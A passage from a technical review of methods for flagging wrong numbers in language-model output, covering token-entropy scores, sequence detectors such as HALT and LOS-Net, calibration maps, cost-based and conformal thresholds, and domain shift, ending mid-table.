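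EPR = (1/T) × Σₜ Hₜ, where Hₜ = −Σₖ pₖ,ₜ log₂ pₖ,ₜ

Here pₖ,ₜ is the probability of the k-th most likely token at position t, and k runs only over the 10 to 20 tokens that an interface returns. In the earlier example of the dose "12.5", the digits had probabilities of 0.98 and the decimal point 0.70. If each token had only one alternative, the entropy would be 0.88 bits at the decimal point and 0.14 bits at each digit. The EPR would be 0.33 bits, so averaging entropies hides much of the uncertainty at the decimal point, as averaging probabilities does.

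Moslonka and colleagues therefore trained a weighted version that also includes the largest value at each rank. With sₖ,ₜ for the single term −pₖ,ₜ log₂ pₖ,ₜ, it is

weighted EPR = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ × (mean of sₖ,ₜ over t) + Σₖ γₖ × (maximum of sₖ,ₜ over t)

Logistic regression on labelled answers sets the weights β and γ and turns the result into a confidence between 0 and 1. In four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, the plain EPR had AUROCs of 0.746 to 0.814 on TriviaQA and 0.625 to 0.682 on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. The weighted version, trained on some TriviaQA questions and tested on others, reached 0.820 to 0.858. For several models, using more than 8 to 10 alternatives per token helped little. Moslonka and colleagues did not test multi-step reasoning, so their results don't show how well EPR would work on calculations.

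The calibrated entropy score (CES) does have results on word problems. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, start with a reference collection of token entropies from earlier answers. For any entropy h, F₀(h) is the share of the collection at or below h. The score combines the average and the largest entropy in the new answer:

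CES = √(F₀(average H) × F₀(largest H))

The CES ranges from 0 to 1, and a high value suggests an error. If an answer's average entropy is higher than 90% of the reference values and its largest entropy is higher than 98%, the CES is √(0.90 × 0.98) = 0.94. F₀ describes how unusual the entropies are, not how often such answers are wrong, so the score is not a calibrated probability despite its name, and a CES of 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance of error.

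Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions, with 500 answers each. The table below shows AUROCs for two of the models on word problems. The CES in the table uses a reference built without labels. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT both compare several answers to the same question, and FAVA is a language model trained to find errors in text.

| Score | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, SVAMP | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, SVAMP |
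|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES | 0.685 | 0.792 | 0.669 | 0.692 |
| Perplexity | 0.668 | 0.781 | 0.682 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.525 | 0.767 | 0.536 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.475 | 0.590 |
| FAVA | 0.594 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.678 |

An AUROC of 0.685 means that if we pair a right answer with a wrong one, the score ranks the wrong one as safer about three times out of ten. The CES did worse on DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or arithmetic on facts from a passage, with an AUROC of about 0.62 for both models. On word problems, its results are within 0.02 of those of perplexity, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of at least 0.03. These CES results may also be slightly too high, because Villani and colleagues built each reference collection from the same answers they then used to test the score. For these two models, perplexity did about as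 well as the CES, and no other method was consistently better than either.

Villani and colleagues prove that false alarms and misses both become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, assuming that the entropies of successive tokens are independent and that right and wrong answers have different entropy distributions. The test loses power below about ten tokens, and a dose or a price is usually shorter than that. A reviewer can therefore use the score to flag a whole answer as doubtful, but it is much less useful for identifying which number in the answer is wrong.

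### Single numbers in a long output

A reviewer of a results table or a set of accounts needs to know which of its many numbers to check. SALT, a benchmark by Amit and colleagues, comes close to this situation. In one task, a model multiplies two matrices, and a program marks each entry of the result as right only if it matches the correct answer exactly, so −135 is wrong when the answer is 135. Other tasks involve logic, code, DNA sequences and collecting words from a text. Together, the six main tasks contain more than 50,000 items to mark.

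The scores ranked single items poorly. Within one output, many models had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores ranked whole lines, such as a row of the matrix, better. Pooling the items from all outputs also makes the ranking look better, because a score can then do well just by rating easy problems above hard ones. For someone checking a single long table, the AUROC within one output is more relevant.

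The choice of function for combining the token probabilities affected the results here too. The sum of the log-probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the product of the token probabilities, ranked items significantly better than the other functions did. Several functions did about equally well on calibration. Scores from token probabilities also beat the confidence that models stated in words, in both ranking and calibration.

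Errors in SALT tended to cluster. When 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. In the DNA task, Amit and colleagues changed earlier items and had the model regenerate the next one. They found that mistakes in the earlier text made later ones more likely. So one confirmed error in a generated table is a reason to check the figures after it, even if they score well.

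### Detectors trained on the whole series

The scores described so far reduce an answer to one or two numbers. HALT, a detector by Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), instead uses the log-probabilities of every token, in order. It works in five steps.

1. For each token, software records 20 log-probabilities: those of the token in the text and of the 19 most likely alternatives.
2. It adds five features: the average of the 20 log-probabilities, the rank of the token in the text, the entropy of all 20 options, the entropy of the alternatives alone, and the change in "decision entropy" from the previous token. Decision entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token in the text, after rescaling the 20 probabilities to add up to 1.
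3. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one position at a time and carries information along, runs over the 25 values per token in both directions. Information from later tokens can therefore affect how the detector treats an earlier one.
4. The detector keeps the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly and averages them, so that a short burst of uncertainty is not lost in a long answer.
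5. A final layer turns this average into a probability that the response contains an error.

In the "12.5" example, decision entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.10 at the first two digits and 0.61 at the decimal point. The fifth feature would rise by 0.51 at the decimal point and fall by the same amount at the final 5. A detector can learn to use such a spike, which an average would flatten.

Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, question answering, summarisation and turning data into text. They tested it on these and six other kinds of task, including mathematics. Their main measure, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 scores for wrong and right responses. F1 for wrong responses is the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of wrong responses that the detector flags. The table compares the version of HALT that uses probabilities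 from Llama 3.1 8B with two simple scores and a classifier trained on the text of the same responses.

| Task | Share wrong | HALT | Perplexity | Change in decision entropy | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 0.727 | 0.441 | 0.670 | 0.541 |
| Counting objects | 32% | 0.768 | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.431 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 33% | 0.654 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.586 |
| Common sense | 47% | 0.567 | 0.333 | 0.352 | 0.534 |
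| Code | 62% | 0.477 | 0.431 | 0.620 | 0.462 |
| World knowledge | 80% | 0.769 | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.528 |
| Question answering | 29% | 0.741 | 0.283 | 0.494 | 0.710 |
| Summarisation | 32% | 0.669 | 0.245 | 0.450 | 0.596 |
| Data to text | 64% | 0.729 | 0.392 | 0.422 | 0.601 |
| Chat | 52% | 0.602 | 0.351 | 0.374 | 0.600 |

HALT had the best result of these four methods in nine of the ten tasks. In mathematics, its macro-F1 of 0.727 is a real improvement over the 0.42 that a detector would get by flagging everything. But the change in decision entropy, a single feature with a threshold, came within six points of HALT, which is about the margin of error. A second HALT detector, trained on probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 0.629 in mathematics but only 0.327 in counting objects, where the first scored 0.768. Good results with one model therefore don't guarantee good results with another,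 even when each has its own detector.

The table overstates how much better HALT ranks responses, because macro-F1 depends on the threshold and each method had to use a single threshold for all ten tasks. This greatly lowers the macro-F1 of a score that runs higher in some tasks than in others. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents, perplexity had a macro-F1 of 0.260 and HALT 0.657, but their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.630 and 0.707. Over all ten tasks, HALT's AUROC was 0.72. The paper does not report ECE, so HALT's output is best treated as a ranking rather than a probability until it has been checked against labelled answers.

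The mathematics test also differs from real use because other models wrote most of the responses. Shapiro and colleagues ran the finished text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability of each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. A model might assign a low probability to another model's mistakes but a high probability to its own. On Llama's own answers, the AUROC was 0.90 for SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, but only 0.65 and 0.59 for two other sets, and none of the three sets consists of calculations. The mathematics labels also cover the whole response, including the working, so a high score on that test does not mean that HALT can identify which number is wrong.

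In the paper's comparisons of different designs, HALT's overall macro-F1 rose from 0.593 with one log-probability per token to 0.635 with five and 0.670 with twenty. These results are useful for anyone with limited access to log-probabilities. Classifiers that received only summary statistics of each response reached at most 0.430, so the order and position of the uncertain tokens probably matter a good deal.

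LOS-Net is an earlier detector built on a similar idea. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, sort the probabilities at each position t and keep the K largest, xₜ. They then count how many tokens in the vocabulary were more likely than the one in the text. With this rank rescaled to a number rₜ between −1 and 1, and pₜ for the probability of the token in the text, the input to the network is

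inputₜ = [xₜW, pₜ × rₜ × w₁ + pₜ × w₂]

The network learns the weights in the matrix W and the vectors w₁ and w₂. A small transformer then processes all the positions together and gives the response one score. Bar-Shalom and colleagues prove that LOS-Net can approximate the minimum, maximum and mean of the token probabilities, so it can in principle learn whichever of these rules suits the data. These simple rules treat a digit with a probability of 0.1 the same way whether it is the most likely of many unlikely options or has a rival at 0.9. The rank helps to distinguish the two cases.

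Whether LOS-Net or HALT scores higher depends on who sets the test conditions. Shapiro and colleagues rebuilt LOS-Net at HALT's size and trained it on their own data with 20 log-probabilities per token. Its overall macro-F1 was 0.613, against HALT's 0.670. LOS-Net did better when it used 50 log-probabilities per token and was trained on the same type of question as the test set. Its AUROC was then 0.69 against HALT's 0.65 on HotPotQA, and 0.77 against 0.66 on a set of questions about films. HALT was not trained on either dataset. Neither comparison measures the detection of numerical errors separately.

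Detectors can also learn to find mathematical errors from the text alone. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to mark the wrong parts of solutions written by GPT-4o-mini. Their smallest detector, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.64 for single tokens in wrong solutions to competition problems, and flagged about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions. Unlike HALT's text classifier, whose training data included no mathematics, this detector was trained on mathematical solutions. It also works with models that return no log-probabilities, but it requires running a second language model.

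### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from open-weight models with fewer than 25 billion parameters. Shapiro and colleagues trained a separate HALT detector for each of eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and the detectors' overall macro-F1 ranged from 0.593 to 0.670. The detector for the largest model reached 0.659, slightly below the one for Llama 3.1 8B, so model size alone seems to have little effect on how easy errors are to detect. But these detectors, too, scored text that other models had written.

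There is little evidence on frontier models. Villani and colleagues included GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it, all well behind current models. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their main findings pool all the models and do not show how well token probabilities rank individual numbers for either model. None of the studies covers the GPT-6 models, some of which return no token probabilities.

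These benchmarks are also less informative for better models, which make few errors for a detector to find. Even Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small model by current standards, got only about 55 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions and 8 of the 300 SVAMP questions wrong. With only eight wrong answers, the AUROC can change noticeably if the detector's score for one of them changes. Testing a detector on a stronger model therefore requires harder questions or many more of them.

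## How is a score turned into a chance of error and a threshold?

To decide which numbers to check, a user needs the chance that each one is wrong, and a raw score does not provide it. On GSMHard, for example, Llama-3.1-8B's answer-token score averaged about 0.97, but only 35% of the answers were right. The usual way to estimate the chance of error is to take a set of outputs already marked right or wrong, called a calibration set, and fit a function from the score to the share of outputs that are right. This does not change the language model.

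### Three maps

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a confidence c by a single number, the temperature T:

new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T), where logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.85 at T = 2 and 0.70 at T = 4. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* after finding that the neural networks of the time were overconfident. Software picks the T with the lowest log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome). This can go wrong with few labels, because the calibration set may contain no errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that such a set drives T towards zero, which turns every confidence into near certainty. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

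Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across one half, because a confidence of one half has log-odds of 0, and 0 divided by T is still 0. Even at T = 100, a confidence of 0.97 only falls to 0.509. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that if a model's confidences are all above one half but its accuracy is below one half, its ECE stays above one half minus the accuracy at any temperature. Shen had eleven small models state their confidence as a number on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature hit the upper limit of the search. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, got 22.4% of one set right, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and temperature scaling brought it to 0.283.

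This limit applies when temperature scaling acts on a single confidence. It can also act on the whole distribution over the vocabulary, by raising every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.90. If one other token has the remaining 0.10, T = 2 lowers the 0.90 to 0.75. If 1,000 tokens share the 0.10 equally, it falls to 0.09. This version can move a probability across one half, but it needs the full distribution, and an interface that returns only 20 alternatives doesn't provide that.

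Platt scaling adds a second number:

new confidence = σ(a × s + b)

Here s is the score, often in log-odds. The slope a plays the same role as 1/T, and b shifts all the log-odds up or down. With a = 1 and b = −4.1, a confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.35, which no temperature could achieve. For Gemma3-1B on school science questions, Shen reports an ECE of 0.687 before calibration, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to an average of the raw values from which a Llama model computes its token probabilities. They fitted it on half of a set of exam questions, and the ECE on the other half fell from 0.183 to 0.090. But Platt scaling can only fit one S-shaped curve, so it cannot fully correct a score that is too high in the middle of its range and accurate at both ends.

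Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. For example, take the ten outputs A to J from the first example, but suppose that output I was right and output G was wrong. From the lowest score to the highest, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The curve would fall after the 1 for output I, so the method pools I with the two zeros that follow, H and G, and gives all three their average, one third. The map is then 0 for J, one third for I, H and G, and 1 for the other six.

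Isotonic regression is flexible enough to assign a confidence of exactly 1 on the basis of six correct outputs, which are far too few to justify it. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, recommends Platt scaling for small samples and says that isotonic regression does as well or better from about 1,000 examples. Because isotonic regression fits a step function, it also gives some different scores the same confidence. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

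### Gains on word problems

Ma and colleagues fitted these maps for the five models and three sets of word problems described earlier. They tested each map on the same kind of questions they had used to fit it. The table gives the ECE of the answer-token score, using the arithmetic mean.

| Model and test set | Before | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
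| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSM8K | 0.304 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSMHard | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, GSMHard | 0.637 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
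| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all ten rows, and on SVAMP too. The Llama models got far fewer than half the answers right on GSMHard, but temperature scaling still did well there because Ma and colleagues applied it to the whole distribution at each token. The calibration sets were large, with 7,473 examples for GSM8K, 919 for GSMHard and 700 for SVAMP.

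Calibration also removed most of the differences between scores. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the ECE was 0.457 for the whole-response score and 0.622 for the answer-token score. Isotonic regression lowered these to 0.055 and 0.064, a difference well within the margin of error. When the ECE was already low, refitting sometimes raised it. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

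The fitted map can change a lot with the calibration set. For P(True) from Llama-3.1-8B, Platt scaling gave a = 0.53 and b = 0.48 on GSM8K, and a = 0.57 and b = −1.74 on GSMHard. If the map acts on log-odds, a P(True) of 0.9 means an 84% chance of being right on GSM8K but 38% on GSMHard.

As few as 50 labelled calibration examples substantially lowered the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B on all three sets. This conflicts less with scikit-learn's advice than it seems to. With 50 labels, we can estimate a model's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points either way. That is enough to show that an average confidence of 0.97 should be nearer 0.35, but not to work out the shape of the curve near the top, where most accepted numbers lie.

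GSMHard needed fewer labels than the easier sets because a random sample of it contains more errors, and confident wrong answers reveal overconfidence. Among 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, about 33 would be wrong on GSMHard but only 9 on GSM8K. Overconfidence is therefore harder to detect in an accurate system. If 1% of its numbers are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

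Ma and colleagues suggest sampling wrong answers more often, but a map fitted to that sample reflects too high a base rate of errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a correction that holds if the sample and real outputs differ only in their base rate. It multiplies the stated odds of an error by the real base-rate odds and divides by the sample's base-rate odds. If half the sample is wrong but only 1% of real outputs are, a stated 50% chance of error becomes 1%, and a stated 90% becomes 8%.

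### What a low ECE can hide

The choice of groups, or bins, often changes the ECE only slightly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares five ways of binning one model's confidences. The ECE ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but the calibration methods ranked in the same order each time. Temperature scaling always beat isotonic regression, the reverse of the result on word problems. This is probably because each map was fitted on only part of a set of 1,065 items.

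Binning matters more when the scores cluster on a few values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence by up to about 13%, because most of the stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is far less stable. Ma and colleagues found that it rose from 0.017 with 10 bins to 0.858 with 30 for one score from Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP.

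Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. For example, if 100 numbers score 0.91 and are all right, and another 100 score 0.99 but only 90 are right, then in a bin from 0.9 to 1 the average score and the share right are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet both groups are off by 0.09, and the higher-scoring numbers are less reliable. Narrower bins would separate the two groups but leave fewer outputs in each bin. No other formula fully solves the problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of squared ECE is sure to approach the true value as data grow without assumptions about the data.

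The most serious weakness of ECE is that a useless score can have an ECE of zero, like the constant 0.70 in the first example. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy always gives an ECE of zero. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, giving every answer a confidence of 0.35 would produce a lower ECE than the 0.064 from isotonic regression.

Such a constant is also a useful baseline for the Brier score. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.606 to 0.219, but a constant 0.35 scores 0.228. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it lowered the score from 0.298 to 0.210, the same as a constant would get. Nearly all the improvement came from correcting the average confidence, and very little from distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

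### Why calibration does not improve the ranking

AUROC depends only on which output scores higher in each pair of one right and one wrong output. Applying a strictly increasing map to the scores never changes which is higher or creates a tie, so the AUROC stays the same.

If a detector accepts outputs scoring above 0.95 and the map turns 0.95 into 0.60, a threshold of 0.60 on the new scores accepts the same outputs. Shen proves that the map leaves every available combination of coverage and error rate unchanged. Calibration lets a user interpret a threshold as a probability, but it doesn't help the detector catch more errors for the same number of false alarms. Gemma3-12B, for instance, got 89.2% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, barely better than guessing.

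Some fitted maps are not strictly increasing, so they can change the AUROC. Isotonic regression creates ties, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. In the changed example with ten outputs, pooling I, H and G raises the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95, but only on the labels used to fit the map. Platt scaling reverses the ranking if the slope is negative, as it was for Qwen3-4B-Instruct's P(True) on SVAMP. Temperature scaling over the whole vocabulary can also change the order, since a token at 0.90 may drop to 0.75 or to 0.09 depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. None of these effects dependably improves a weak score.

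### A threshold from costs

Once a number has a calibrated chance of error p, costs determine whether to check it. Elkan's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let M be the cost of a miss and C the cost of a check. Accepting the number costs p × M on average, and checking it costs C, if the reviewer always finds the error. So the number should go to review when

p × M > C, or equivalently p > C / M

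The table applies this to two invented cases.

| | Attendance figure in a staff newsletter | Dose in a discharge letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $2 | $2 |
| Cost of a miss | $40 | $20,000 |
| Review if the chance of error exceeds | 5% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost of accepting at a 2% chance of error | $0.80 | $400 |

With the same 2% chance of error, it is better to accept the attendance figure and check the dose, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them. The consequences of an error can also differ between numbers of the same kind. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the full amount, so the right threshold depends on that amount. An accounts department could likewise set a lower threshold for checking total revenue than for checking a minor expense.

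Reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches a share r of all errors, a check is worth its cost when r × p × M > C. At r = 0.8, the threshold for the attendance figure rises from 5% to 6.25%. The cost of a check must also be the same whether the number is right or wrong, because the reviewer spends the same time on it. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known set of loan data for a similar inconsistency. The table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

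Calibration usually isn't accurate enough to support a threshold of 0.01%. Isotonic regression may estimate that the highest-scoring numbers have zero chance of error, and the rule would then never send them to review, however serious an error would be. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted doses is below 0.01%, a hospital would need about 30,000 labelled doses without a single error. Until it has them, following the rule in effect means checking every dose.

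With enough labels, a user can skip mapping scores to probabilities and choose the raw-score threshold with the lowest total cost on the calibration set. This loses nothing when all numbers have the same costs, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change which sets of outputs a threshold can accept. A calibrated probability is more convenient when costs differ between numbers or change.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

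Conformal prediction methods provide a guarantee from a finite calibration set, however good or poor the score is. The basic version returns a set of possible answers instead of a single answer.

1. For each of n calibration examples, compute how badly the correct answer fits the model, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Choose the tolerated failure rate α and sort these n values. Take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest.
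3. For a new question, return every answer whose value is at or below the cutoff.

A conformal prediction set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α if every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the new example's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For a dose, the set might be {50 mg, 500 mg}, so the dose needs checking. Sets with only one dose may still be wrong more than 10% of the time, because the 90% is an average over sets of all sizes.

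In free text this is hard to compute, since a correct answer can take many forms. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore score the answer that the model actually gave and withhold it if the score is too poor. With perplexity as the score, they set the cutoff by the same rule, which guarantees that the system answers at least a share 1 − α of questions. A second formula gives a lower bound on the share of those answers that are right:

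(share of right answers kept) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × (share right in the calibration set)

Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are right, and the system keeps 70% of all answers, including 85% of the right ones. The bound is about 73%, up from 60% without abstention. The bound is calculated as if the accuracy in the calibration set were the true accuracy, so it is less reliable when the set is small. On six sets of questions, the full method, which also uses signals from inside the network, averaged 75% accuracy among the answers it kept. That is a clear improvement but still far too low for doses.

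The guarantee from conformal risk control, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses it, limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. A system that never answers therefore meets any limit, and a system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an error rate of only 5% by this measure.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) controls the error rate among accepted answers instead. The method fixes K candidate thresholds in advance and uses the calibration set to compute an upper confidence limit on that rate for each. Among the thresholds whose limit is below the target, it chooses the one that accepts the most answers. If none qualifies, it returns no threshold. To be 95% sure that the chosen threshold meets the target, each limit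 must hold with a confidence of 1 − 0.05/K, because any of the K limits could be wrong by chance. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this division by K, so software copied from it would not have the guarantee.

Such guarantees need many labels. If all 50 accepted answers in a calibration set are right, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 5.8% for a single threshold and 11.3% for one chosen from 20. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes 299 accepted answers without an error, or 597 with 20 candidate thresholds. Shen used a similar method with 200 calibration questions. It found a threshold for only three of the 22 combinations of model and test when the target error rate was 20%, and for none when the target was 10%.

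More labels don't help if the model makes too many errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of outputs that any method must withhold. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a base rate μ and a target α, it is

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Llama-3.1-8B got 65% of GSMHard wrong. Even with a perfect score, which would withhold only wrong answers, reducing the error rate to 5% among the remaining answers would require withholding at least 63% of all answers. A real score also withholds some right answers, so it must withhold more than that.

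All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, which a new patient group, a new document template or a model update can break. A threshold certified on school mathematics has no guarantee for discharge letters, even if the same model writes both. The confidence limits are also calculated as if the calibration examples were independent. Ten numbers from the same letter are not independent if one misread table makes several of them wrong, so 500 numbers from 50 letters provide less evidence than 500 from separate letters.

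## What happens when a tuned detector is moved to another domain?

Suppose a developer tunes a detector on 1,000 numbers from a public benchmark, 200 of which are wrong. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 160 of the 200 wrong numbers (80%) and 80 of the 800 right ones (10%), so 67% of its flags are correct. If the developer then uses it on discharge letters or company accounts, some of these percentages will change and others may not, depending on how the new domain differs from the benchmark.

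### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the whole input, s for the score and y for whether the number is right. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of domain shift:

- covariate shift, or different inputs: P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same
- label shift, or a different base rate: P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same
- conditional shift, or a changed relation between score and correctness: P(y | s) changes

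The table applies an invented example of each to the same detector, with 1,000 numbers in every column.

| | Source domain | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 200 | 347 | 10 | 200 |
| Flagged numbers | 240 | 480 | 107 | 240 |
| Flagged numbers that are wrong | 160 | 320 | 8 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 67% | 7.5% | 25% |
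| Share of errors caught | 80% | 92% | 80% | 30% |
| Share of right numbers flagged | 10% | 25% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Share of unflagged numbers that are wrong | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 18% |

In the covariate column, the new documents contain a higher proportion of difficult passages, so twice as many numbers fall below the threshold and need review. The detector now flags a quarter of the correct numbers. The chance of error is still 67% for a low score and 5.3% for a high one, so a calibration map from the source domain would remain accurate.

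Under label shift, the detector catches the same share of errors and flags the same share of correct numbers, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms because there are far fewer errors. Conditional shift does the most damage in this example. The base rate and the number of flags are the same as in the source domain, but the model now makes most of its mistakes confidently, perhaps because it often picks the wrong formula. The detector misses 140 of the 200 errors, and someone who watched only the number of flags would not notice the change.

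Real changes of domain usually mix these shifts, and one can cause another. Different inputs can get the same score, so a change in the mix of inputs can change how often numbers with that score are wrong. Suppose 80% of the high-scoring numbers in the source domain are copied from a document, with 1% of them wrong, and the other 20% are calculated, with 21% of them wrong. Overall, 5% of the high-scoring numbers are wrong. If half of the high-scoring numbers in the new domain are calculated, the error rate rises to 11%, even though the model copies and calculates as accurately as before.

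### The same detector at a lower base rate

Label shift is the easiest of the three to work out. If a share π of all numbers is wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

At π = 20%, precision is 0.16 / 0.24, or 67%. At π = 1%, it is 0.008 / 0.107, or 7.5%. A reviewer would go from finding two errors in every three flagged numbers to finding one in about 13. When π is below about 11%, most flags are false alarms. To restore 67% precision at π = 1%, the detector would have to flag only 0.4% of the correct numbers instead of 10%, and a threshold that strict would probably miss many more errors.

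Moving from a low base rate to a high one is more dangerous. With the same detector and threshold, about one in 450 unflagged numbers is wrong at a 1% base rate, so accepting them without review may seem safe, but at 20%, one in 19 is wrong.

AUROC doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Calibrated probabilities do become wrong, but under pure label shift, a user who knows the new base rate could fix them with Elkan's correction of the odds, which turns the 67% into 7.5%.

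The base rate of wrong answers, π, can differ widely even between public question sets. For *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) collected 200 answers to each of three sets from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models got 2.5% of answers wrong on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science questions), 74% on Natural Questions (questions people typed into a search engine) and 93% on TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). Cherif then tuned thresholds for six detection methods on each set and applied them to all three. The table gives the average F1 for wrong answers, and its last row gives the F1 from flagging every answer, 2π / (1 + π).

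| Threshold tuned on | Used on ARC-Challenge | Used on Natural Questions | Used on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The thresholds tuned on the two difficult sets do no better than flagging every answer, although they seem to transfer perfectly between those sets. Flagging nearly every answer raises F1 when most answers are wrong, but a threshold that does this is useless on a set with few errors. The ARC-Challenge figures are very uncertain because that set had only five wrong answers. The results mainly show how far a threshold can depend on the base rate of errors in the data used to tune it. They aren't direct evidence about token probabilities, because the six methods compare repeated answers, ask a model to judge them or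 check them against other text.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a similar failure in a classifier that labels harmful Polish text. When they fitted its thresholds on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts counted as crime-related, the classifier flagged crime in every safe text. Its scores still ranked texts well on that benchmark, although they were much too low to read as probabilities. Two changes to its training improved results on familiar data but worsened them on the benchmark. The detector that scores best on the source domain may therefore not be the one that transfers best.

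### Calibration maps on harder questions

Ma and colleagues tested transfer on scores from token probabilities. They fitted maps to the answer-token scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, separately on GSM8K and GSMHard, then applied each map unchanged to another set or another model. The table gives the ECE before and after mapping.

| Map fitted on | Used on | No map | Isotonic | Temperature |
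|---|---|---|---|---|
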